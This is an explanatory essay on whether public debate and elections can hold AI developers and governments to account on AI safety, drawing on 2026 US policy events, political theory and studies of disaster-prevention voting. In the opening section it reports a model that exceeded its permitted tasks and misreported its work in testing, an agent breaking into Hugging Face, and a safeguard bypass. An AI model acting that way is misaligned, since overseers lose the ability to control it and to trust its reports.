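# Public debate and elections as a check on AI safety

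## What does it mean for the public to oversee AI safety?

The public oversees AI safety when ordinary citizens use open debate and their votes to try to make governments and AI companies manage the dangers of advanced AI. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, such as a criminal having a model write the code for a break-in, and systems acting outside human control. The effects of data centers on their neighbors (noise, water, power bills) are a separate issue, although election campaigns often conflate the two.

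The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. At present they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. "Frontier" has no settled legal definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in July 2026, that would set the threshold by training cost and revenue. The computing used to train a system must have cost over $100 million, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

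### Who decides today

In the United States in late 2026, if a developer's own tests show that a new model is dangerous, it is mostly up to the company whether to release it anyway.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI set that bar itself and made its own decision about the trade-off behind it. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model gave up less easily on hard tasks, and the company had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would carry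 on without permission.

Earlier the same month, OpenAI had rated another model, GPT-6 Astra, "critical" on its own scale of cybersecurity danger, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and attack secure systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did release that model, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. Both decisions may have been right, but no federal statute required OpenAI to get anyone else's consent to either.

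The federal government has a role in AI releases, though its extent is hard to determine. Formally, the arrangement is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified benchmark, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the scheme authorizes a mandatory license.

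This has gone less smoothly in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, though the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, after Anthropic trained a filter that it said blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Meanwhile, the administration had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers it approved, and OpenAI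 did so, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

In July, unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration now dictated who got access to new models, while the White House called participation voluntary. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already raised the possibility, in its analysis of the June order, that officials would use the early-access period to impose "soft mandates". The events of June make the sources' version more believable, because a company that has just watched the government shut down a rival's product overnight has good reason to treat a request as mandatory.

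So the decision lies with the developer and a small number of officials, and the public mostly hears about it afterwards.

### Explaining and removing

Electoral accountability is the power of voters to make officials explain their conduct and to remove them for it. To explain their conduct, officials must give reasons, in a hearing or in print, that other people can check. If voters can also remove them, they have a motive to make sure those reasons are good.

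Getting an explanation from decision-makers and being able to punish them are separate parts of oversight, and in AI policy the public often has only one. Voters who disliked the June shutdown could punish the president's party in November, but much of what they knew about the reasons for it came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the story. The threat of removal was also weaker than usual because the Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters can punish him only through his party. A congressional committee can summon company executives and demand answers, but no electorate can dismiss them. Voters influence a developer indirectly, through officials who can write rules for it.

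Between elections, much of the public's oversight depends on contestation, which is open challenge to a decision by people who can force a reply or a change. Anthropic publicly disputed the June directive on the day it arrived, negotiated with the government, and had Fable 5 back on sale in under three weeks. A citizen who thought the model should have stayed off sale had no comparable way to force a reply or a change. The White House order of 2 June doesn't provide one either, because it ends with the standard clause that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

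Salience is how much an issue weighs in a person's attention or vote, as distinct from which side the person takes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". Someone can sincerely take that side and still base their vote on another issue, such as the price of groceries.

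### From information to enforcement

A citizen's worry has to pass through seven links before it changes what a developer does. Any of them can break.

1. Information reaches the public. Someone outside the company and the government has to learn what the tests found or what went wrong. This fails when a developer claims the results as a trade secret (commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential) or when officials sit on them. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September.
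2. Opinions form. People need some view of which risks are tolerable and who should curb the rest. This fails when the evidence is so technical, or the experts so divided, that people simply borrow their party's view.
3. The issue gains weight. This fails when the voters who worry about AI worry more about something else.
4. Candidates take positions. A position has to be definite enough for a voter to tell two candidates apart, and this link fails when both promise that "something" will happen about AI.
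5. Votes, or the fear of losing them, change behavior. Much of this works through retrospective voting, in which people judge how things have gone under the incumbent and pay less attention to promises. It fails in safe seats, and it may fail when a politician has prevented a disaster that nobody then sees.
6. Legislators make law. This fails through deadlock, or because the law misses its target. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their text covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.
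7. Someone enforces the law. This fails when an agency lacks the staff, the expertise or the access to check, or when its powers arrive too late to matter.

If each of the seven links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 21% of the time (0.8 to the seventh power). The 80% is an illustration rather than an estimate, and the real links are not independent. Secrecy, for example, weakens both ends of the chain, because an agency struggles to enforce a rule about tests it cannot see.

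The arithmetic is also too pessimistic because politicians act on what they expect voters to do. A senator who thinks AI will be a dangerous issue in two years may write a bill now, before most of her constituents have an opinion, in which case the middle of the chain matters less than it seems to. Laws can also repair the first link for future decisions. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's written rules for testing its models and deciding which dangers require which safeguards. Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority, the public or both when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm.

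Voting is a coarse way to express a view on AI safety, and some reformers want to supplement it. Ahead of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that works with parliaments abroad, suggested that legislatures try citizens' assemblies. Organizers choose an assembly's members by lottery to mirror the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

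### Companies, regulators and courts

Other institutions can judge a new model's release faster and with more knowledge than voters can, and nobody proposes a referendum on each one. The case for oversight through elections rests largely on how elections can support those institutions.

Developers know the most about their own systems. OpenAI's staff could see how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved months or years before any voter would have felt the consequences. But developers also set their own safety standards, and can lower them under pressure from rivals who may have lowered theirs. On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that is meant to strengthen self-governance. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to verify those controls,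 outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board to review the audits and see that the company fixes the problems they find. In December the signers agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and, in the wording quoted by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), said they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism and no penalty for a company that misses a date. Congress could give companies a stronger reason to meet the dates by credibly threatening legislation.

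Expert regulators work outside the company but can still interpret its test results. The federal government has such experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but they test models only under voluntary agreements. Three proposals in Congress would go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given how fast the technology is advancing.

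A regulator of this kind needs a statute and a budget, and elected legislators provide both. It also needs protection against capture, in which an agency gradually comes to serve the industry it regulates. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy includes that warning when it suggests licenses. Anthropic has asked for a statute. In its June statement, the company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is transparent and based on law and technical fact.

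Courts can hold a developer liable only after someone suffers harm, sues, and proves who caused it. This works better for a data leak than for a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay. The prospect of damages can still make a developer careful beforehand. In October, a White House task force began considering whether existing liability law can hold AI companies to account. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation, in which Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. Only legislators can pass the SAFE AI Act, which would change the liability rules that judges apply. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

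### The American machinery

Most of the evidence on whether public debate and elections work as a check on AI safety comes from the United States, where a few features of the political system determine how much influence public demands can have.

Candidates usually face voters twice. In a primary, a party's supporters choose its candidate (some states let other voters take part), and in the general election the parties' candidates compete. Where one party always wins the general election, the primary decides who takes the seat, and far fewer people vote in it. A legislator in such a seat has more to fear from a challenger in her own party than from the other party's candidate. Super PACs spend money in both elections. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

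Voters can also decide questions of law directly, through state, county or city ballot measures, though the United States has no federal version. In November 2026 voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Ballot measures suit data centers well because a county can refuse to host a building, though it has little say over whether a company in San Francisco releases a model.

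A federal law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they need at least four Republicans. The president can veto the bill, and Trump has so far encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators, 11 more than the Democrats have, and 290 representatives, roughly 30 more than they have.

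When Congress is stuck, voters can turn to state law, but Congress can still preempt it by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. A federal rule can be a floor, which leaves states free to demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was at first close to a ceiling. It would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would keep the more protective state laws and displace the weaker ones. By 4 December, when Hashim and colleagues compared her revised bill with MONITOR and SAFE, none of the three would have overridden a stronger state law. AP reported the same day that Congress as a whole had not agreed on the point, so voters in California or New York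 could not yet know whether a state law they won would survive federal legislation.

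## Why should the public, and not only experts and companies, decide how much AI risk to accept?

Political theory offers at least four arguments that the public should help decide how much AI risk is acceptable, even though most voters cannot tell a good safety test from a bad one. These arguments rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

### Bearing the risk

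The simplest argument starts from who gets hurt.

1. The release of a powerful model exposes people to serious harm whether or not they use it.
2. People should have a say in decisions that expose them to serious harm.
3. Therefore people outside the company should have a say in the release.

The all-affected principle is the idea that people should have a say in what affects them. AISIG's *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political* takes it from the American political scientist Robert Dahl and applies it to AI. A patient can be harmed when her hospital loses its records in an attack planned with a model that neither she nor the hospital ever used. Companies can't answer her, as they could in most markets, by saying that customers who dislike a product can stop buying it.

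Taken literally, the principle is too broad. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice deeply affects all four men, but none of them should get a vote. So the principle must cover only serious risks that people have not agreed to run and that nobody had a right to impose on them. It then applies to the patient, because strangers have no right to endanger her, but not to the suitors, because they have no right to marry the woman. Even this narrower principle doesn't specify what counts as "a say", which could be anything from a comment form to a veto.

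### Power without control

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, meaning without having to answer to that person's interests. A slave with a kind master may never suffer any interference, but he still lives at the master's mercy. This argument can also be applied to AI.

1. Someone who holds unchecked power over other people dominates them, even if he uses the power well.
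2. Frontier developers and a few officials hold nearly unchecked power over risks that could reach almost anyone.
3. Domination is wrong in itself.
4. Therefore the public should have control over that power, however well its holders behave.

Even if OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company could have forced it to, which on Pettit's view is still a problem.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, point out that anyone who defends public participation by its results has to give it up as soon as some other arrangement produces better ones. They avoid this problem by asking instead whether developers treat the people they affect as equals. They build on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, for whom justice includes taking part in deciding the conditions of one's own actions. They also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues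 (2019), in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, although 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that people may have found out that the algorithm's division was already the best available. In any case, the experiment measured whether people felt fairly treated, and people can feel that way even when they are not treated as equals.

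Exposing someone to a small risk may not count as interfering in her choices, because Pettit meant deliberate interference and an accident is not deliberate. His defenders could reply that deciding which dangers other people live with is a large power over them, whether or not an accident happens. The argument also applies to governments. The Commerce Department used a power that the public could barely check when it issued its June order against Fable 5. Moving decisions from companies to officials reduces domination only if the public controls the officials.

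### "Safe enough"

William Lowrance drew a distinction in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) that safety specialists still use: people measure risk, but they judge safety.

1. To call a model safe enough to release is to judge that its risks are acceptable.
2. That judgment depends on how much weight to give different harms and benefits, and on who gets which.
3. Technical expertise can supply estimates of the harms and benefits but not the weights.
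4. Therefore technical experts have no special authority over the final judgment.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 shows the limits of technical estimates. Suppose the new filter misses one in every 100 attempts to get around the model's safeguards, close to the rate the company reported, and that attempts are independent. Someone who tries 100 times then has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Engineers can check both figures, but whether the figures are good enough depends on what that person could do next, what everyone else loses while the model is off sale, and how to weigh one against the other.

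The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a related case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. A passage quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* lists human rights, social justice and democracy among the things safety work should protect. At a workshop that Stanford HAI (2024) wrote up, Lazar described safety as a "normative" goal, which technical work alone cannot set.

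People disagree even about which harms count as AI safety problems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want the field to include bias and privacy along with catastrophes, and they note that its boundaries influence whom politicians treat as an expert. A critic quoted in Semafor thinks that broadening the field this way confuses threats to civilization with complaints about image generators. No laboratory test could settle that dispute, which is some evidence that safety involves values.

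But even if experts have no special authority over values, it doesn't follow that voters do. That conclusion also requires the premise that, where people reasonably disagree about values, nobody's values should count for more than anyone else's.

### What a small group misses

The philosopher John Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a group of people who think differently can solve problems that a group of experts who think alike cannot.

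1. People in different positions notice different harms and errors.
2. A small group with similar training and incentives misses some of them.
3. Therefore decisions about risk will be better if they draw on what a wide public notices.

Murphy and Taylor (2023) argue in *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* that local knowledge makes AI systems less harmful, provided organizers think carefully about who takes part. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that if companies and their technical specialists run risk management alone, they will adopt practices that suit their own workflows and still leave too much harm.

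Dewey's point applies to some harms more than others. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a policy forum in *Science*, separates risks that already hurt people, such as scams and sexual images made without consent, from risks with only partial evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Victims of scams know things that developers don't, but nobody has yet lived through a large loss of control, so fairly few people have the relevant knowledge.

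### Why asking people is not enough

Some developers have tried consulting the public. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution" that guides its chatbot, Claude. Meta piloted citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI funded research on democratic ways to govern AI. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that such exercises shift much power to the public, because the company keeps control at every stage. It picks the participants, although nobody can list in advance everyone a general-purpose model will affect. It also picks the questions, so it could ask how politely a model should refuse a request but leave out questions that threaten its business, such as whether to train the model at all. Interviews with AI practitioners suggest that commercial labs mostly want quick input on narrow points and rarely involve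 the public in setting the agenda. Afterward, the company decides which recommendations are feasible.

Cohen and Suzor want people to have more room to challenge decisions. Pettit compares citizens to a law's authors when they vote and to its editors when they challenge it. A company that runs a consultation gives them neither role. Cohen and Suzor set three conditions.

- People must be able to organize. A lone complainant seldom has the money or the technical knowledge to take on a developer, yet most existing rights of appeal are for individuals. Some courts also require a concrete injury, which stops people from suing over a harm that has not happened yet.
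- Power must be divided among bodies that can check each other. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving clear reasons. Staff threatened to resign, investors applied pressure, and he came back. The board had the formal power to remove him, and it lost partly because it had not explained itself to anyone whose support it needed.
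- Outsiders need information that the company does not control, since otherwise they can only argue with its own account of itself.

Australia's "robodebt" scandal shows that public challenge can work, though slowly. The government had used an automated system to demand money from welfare recipients, often unlawfully. Complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission exposed it. No single channel was enough, even though this was a government program that ombudsmen and senators had clear powers to investigate.

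Most of Cohen and Suzor's examples involve content moderation, platform work or public benefits, where an error recurs and someone can still correct it. If a model helped to start an epidemic, there would be no second chance to correct the error. For the worst risks, people therefore have to be able to challenge the tests and thresholds before release. Contestation also favors groups that are already organized. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that companies listen most to groups that bring in revenue.

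### Voter ignorance

Optimists about voters often rely on the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about choices between two options. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has a 49 percent chance instead, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors often lean the same way, so they do not cancel out. He compared the American public's beliefs about the economy with those of economists and found that the public shared certain errors, such as underrating the benefits of trade with foreigners. Voters have little reason to correct such errors because one vote almost never decides an election, so holding a comforting false belief does them no harm. If most people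 took their picture of AI from films or advertisements, their errors would also lean the same way.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right not to live under the decisions of an incompetent electorate, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. He is willing to consider giving knowledgeable citizens extra votes or a veto. Like the people who want a public say over AI, Brennan objects to some people imposing serious risks on others, but he is concerned with the risks that voters impose.

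Voters can choose how cautious to be and leave specialists to design the tests, but this only partly answers the objection, because voters still have to judge whether the specialists are succeeding. A better reply is to hold the alternatives to Brennan's standard too. Frontier developers are knowledgeable but earn money from releases, and a jury that owned shares in the defendant's company would not be competent, however well informed. Independent experts have less at stake, but their predictions about loss of control and AI-enabled attacks differ widely. Giving extra votes to citizens who pass an exam would require someone to write it, and many of those who passed an exam on AI would work in the industry.

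The objection that experts should decide is sound for technical questions, such as which evaluation best detects deception in a model. It is much weaker for the question of how much danger to accept in exchange for which benefits, because no group of experts knows the answer.

### Against "democratizing AI"

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises a different objection, which would hold even if voters were well informed. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, and that new forums would duplicate existing institutions. He adds that participation uses resources, which creates injustices of its own, and that participants can overlook moral problems. For example, if every AI product had a public panel, retired people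 and lobbyists would attend but people with two jobs would not, and the panels would repeat the work of a legislature that already answers to all of them.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to skeptics in general, identifying eight arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. For AI safety, though, Himmelreich's objection needs less rebuttal than its title suggests, because he objects to new forms of participation. He would rather make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic, and elected legislators overseeing a competent regulator would fit that well. His point about duplication is also weaker for the release of frontier models, because US federal law so far offers very little to duplicate.

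### Too little time, and too much danger

A frontier developer can release several models between elections. If a democracy stops to debate, rivals that don't may pull ahead, and the public may end up with no influence over the systems that matter most. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, share the worry about losing influence but draw the opposite conclusion. They think the public may lose its chance to shape artificial general intelligence (AGI), the leading companies' declared aim, if it doesn't act early. In the version of their argument on Tech Policy Press, they cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. Cloning was easier to hold back, though, since few people wanted cloned children and no large industry depended on cloning them.

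More practically, voters and legislators can settle in advance who may stop a release, on what grounds, and who reviews the decision afterward, so the public need not decide each case. The June shutdown shows that governments can already move fast, but no one had agreed beforehand on the grounds for it.

A harder problem is that the public may need information that is dangerous to publish. To judge whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons are adequate, people might need to know what the model can do and how testers got past the safeguards, but publishing those details would help attackers.

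The dilemma is real for methods but much weaker for most other facts. Without learning the method, a voter can know who the testers were, how likely they think serious misuse is, what threshold the company had promised to respect and whether it did. Cohen and Suzor add that governments also keep secrets, such as cabinet papers, but under limits that are public and open to challenge. Someone with clearance can check whether a particular secret deserves protection. The public must still trust people who have seen what it cannot, so it matters a great deal whether the public can remove them.

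### Which public?

All of this assumes a definite public with a right to decide. Theorists call the question of who belongs to that public the boundary problem. A vote cannot solve it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, but the Congress they elect could decide how carefully OpenAI must test a model whose misuse might shut down a power grid in Kenya. Kenyans would have no vote. The U.S. government already used this kind of power over foreigners in June, when the Commerce Department barred them from two models. They could not vote against the administration responsible.

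The all-affected principle would give the Kenyan a vote, but it is very hard to apply. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, pointed out in 2007 that who is affected by a decision depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. The only electorate certain to leave nobody out is one that includes everyone any possible decision might affect. For frontier AI, that is close to all of humanity.

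A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote to the people a government's laws coerce. It fits national elections better, since American law mostly binds people in America. It also excludes the Kenyan, because a safety law for American developers would require nothing of her, even though a weak one might harm her. Other theorists defend national electorates on practical grounds. People who share institutions over many years can learn to compromise and can hold the same officials responsible for their whole record, which an electorate redrawn for each decision could not do.

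Giving votes to a company's employees would not avoid the problem. Stehr (2022) argues in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy* that supporters of workplace democracy have no good reason to limit the vote to workers. Employees do know more than outsiders, and job protection might make it easier for them to object to a release. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the staff used their power to bring him back.

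Future people are worse off than foreigners, because they cannot protest or even answer a survey. At best, someone alive can speak for them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review and advise public bodies but cannot overrule them. In a catastrophe that would also kill people alive today, voters' concern for themselves gives future people some protection. It probably gives too little. Voters who counted only their own lives might accept a 1 percent chance of extinction in return for cures for most diseases, and they would be staking every later generation on that bet. (Philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born lose anything.)

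None of this favors leaving the decision to the companies, whose boards are far smaller than any electorate. But it does show that a national election can make power over AI legitimate for citizens while leaving everyone else as dominated as before. It could even make things worse for people abroad, because a company with customers in Kenya has some reason to care about Kenyans, whereas American voters might accept a rule that keeps the benefits at home and lets the dangers spread to other countries. Those countries can set conditions for models sold on their own territory, but the conditions won't stop an attack launched from somewhere else. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy wants countries that build little AI but are more exposed to its effects on democracy to have a voice in international rules. That would mean treaties, and a seat for those countries when governments negotiate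 them.

### Do the arguments support elections?

The argument that people should have a say because they bear the risk gives elections the least support. It arguably implies that people with more at stake should have more of a say, but elections give everyone one vote. Jacobin (2026), a socialist magazine, starts from the question of whom AI affects and how deeply, and rejects control by elected officials as well as by companies.

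Elections are also a poor way to collect knowledge. A voter makes one choice between a few candidates to cover hundreds of issues, so nobody can learn from the result about a specific problem, such as a safety filter that fails in Portuguese. Incident reports and public hearings are much better ways to learn about such problems. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore herself came to favor assemblies chosen by lottery over elected ones.

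The argument about values is stronger with the premise that everyone's values count equally. Equal votes respect that premise, although a fair lottery does too. An opinion poll is weaker than a vote because the pollster chooses the questions and nobody has to act on the answers. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, deny that there is a single collective will to measure. They would use polls, and newer AI tools that summarize what people think, to guide public debate but never to make binding decisions. An election does not reveal a collective will either, but it puts a particular person in charge whom voters can later remove.

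The argument from domination supports elections most strongly because it requires public control, and voters can remove officials who would be free to ignore a survey. But a majority can also dominate. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a kind of democracy that imposes the majority's values on everyone else. A person who always loses the vote has little control, so she needs courts, regulators and other ways to challenge decisions between elections. Most of these also depend on elections. For example, a developer can invite outside auditors and dismiss them the following year, and only a legislature can give them a protected position and a legal right to see the test results.

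## Do elections reward politicians for preventing disasters?

Elections can reward politicians for preventing a disaster, but only if voters notice the work or the disaster is likely enough in the next few years that the incumbent fears being blamed for it. Most of the evidence comes from floods and storms, because governments keep records of the damage and the spending.

### Judging by results

Retrospective voting takes little effort because voters don't have to compare two candidates' plans for testing AI models. The political scientist Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981), as summarized by Campbell, Dettrey and Yin in *The Theory of Conditional Retrospective Voting* (2010), distinguishes two versions of the idea. In V. O. Key's version, voters reward good results and punish bad ones. In Anthony Downs's version, they use the past as easily available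 evidence about the future, so a voter who wonders how a party would handle the next crisis looks at how it handled the last one. Fiorina found that Americans gave great weight to the future but based their expectations on past performance.

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models how such voters could control politicians. In the model, voters ignore campaign promises because nobody can hold the winner to them. An official sees how favorable conditions are and then chooses how hard to work. Voters see only the result, which is conditions multiplied by effort, and they re-elect the official if it reaches a cutoff. If the cutoff is 10 and conditions are worth 2, the official needs 5 units of effort and will never supply more. If conditions are worth 0.1, he needs 100 units and may decide that keeping the job isn't worth it and do nothing. So officials give up if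 the cutoff is too high and do little work if it is too low. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment on the paper, corrected part of the solution by showing that voters do better if they start with a high cutoff and lower it over time.

The model depends on results that voters can see, and prevention often produces none. If no flood comes during a mayor's term, a town with a new levee is no drier than a town without one, and it has spent money on the levee. A voter who judges by results will, if anything, prefer the mayor who did nothing. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models an official whom voters can judge only by outcomes, because they can't see his ability or his actions. In this model, when a crisis is rare enough, the official neglects prevention even if the crisis could be catastrophic, and works instead on things that benefit voters if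 it never comes.

### When prevention pays

An incumbent who cares only about votes will act when

p × L × a > c

where p is the chance of a disaster during the term, L is the votes she would lose if it came, a is the share of that loss that prevention would spare her, and c is the votes that prevention itself costs.

Suppose an incumbent would lose 20 percentage points if a disaster happened, and prevention would spare her half of that loss. Prevention also requires a tax increase that would lose her half a point. If the chance of disaster is 2 percent, prevention saves her an expected 0.02 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, which is less than she loses from the tax, so she does nothing. At 10 percent it saves her 1.0 point, and she acts. She would switch at 5 percent, where the expected gain equals the loss from the tax.

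The condition includes the votes a party would lose after a disaster, but not the deaths. A party usually loses more votes after a worse disaster, but only up to a limit. If it would lose every seat after an accident that killed ten thousand people, it has no stronger electoral reason to prevent one that would kill ten million.

The condition also covers only one term at a time. A disaster with a 2 percent chance of happening in each four-year term has an 18 percent chance of happening at least once in ten terms (1 − 0.98¹⁰), but the incumbent in the example would have no reason to act in any of those terms.

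The size of L depends partly on whether the president is running again, which Trump will not be in 2028. Campbell and colleagues found that voters' opinions of a president's record affect the vote significantly more when that president is on the ballot than when a successor from the same party is. They also report that two forecasting models fit past elections better when successors got only half the credit or blame for the economy. If L falls by half in the example, to 10 points, the incumbent party acts only when the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent.

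Politicians have other motives, of course, including conscience and fear for their own families. The condition covers only what elections add to these.

### Floods, relief and votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward prevention. They compared the presidential vote in about 3,100 counties in five elections, from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending over the three years before each election. This spending included relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness before them, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so that a county's usual loyalties or a bad year nationwide for the president's party would not distort the result.

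Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.8 percentage points to the vote for the president's party, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The researchers detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, though they estimate that $1 of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

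In "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy," Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because they won't fund protection until the damage has happened. They did not find that voters have short memories, since money spent in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as money spent over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit probably explains little of their failure to reward preparedness.

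Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but ignored relief that paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness money pays for shared goods, and so would most spending on AI safety, such as tests that keep dangerous models from being released.

Governments can even gain politically from a disaster by providing relief. In August 2002 the Elbe flooded large parts of eastern Germany, about a month before a federal election that most observers expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats (SPD) to lose. The government sent 45,000 soldiers, began paying victims €500 each within days, and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) compared the change in the SPD's vote in the 29 affected districts with the change in the other 270.

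Between 1998 and 2002 the SPD lost about 3 percentage points in the unaffected districts and gained about 4 in the affected ones, so the flood response added about 7 points. The comparison is believable because the SPD's vote had moved almost identically in both groups between 1994 and 1998. About 2 points of the gain remained in 2005, and by 2009 it was no longer clearly detectable. In 2002 Schröder's coalition stayed in power with four seats more than it needed.

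Bechtel and Hainmueller conclude from this that gratitude can outlast a single election, although they treat their figures as an upper limit because the help was so large and so visible. Their result is discouraging for prevention, because if a well-handled flood wins votes, L is negative, and an incumbent who thinks only of votes has no reason to prevent the flood. Even if the flood had lost the incumbent votes, preventing it would have gained few, since a flood that severe comes once every 500 to 1,000 years and its chance in a four-year term is at most 0.8 percent. With the illustrative values of 20 points and one half, preventing it would have been worth at most 0.08 points.

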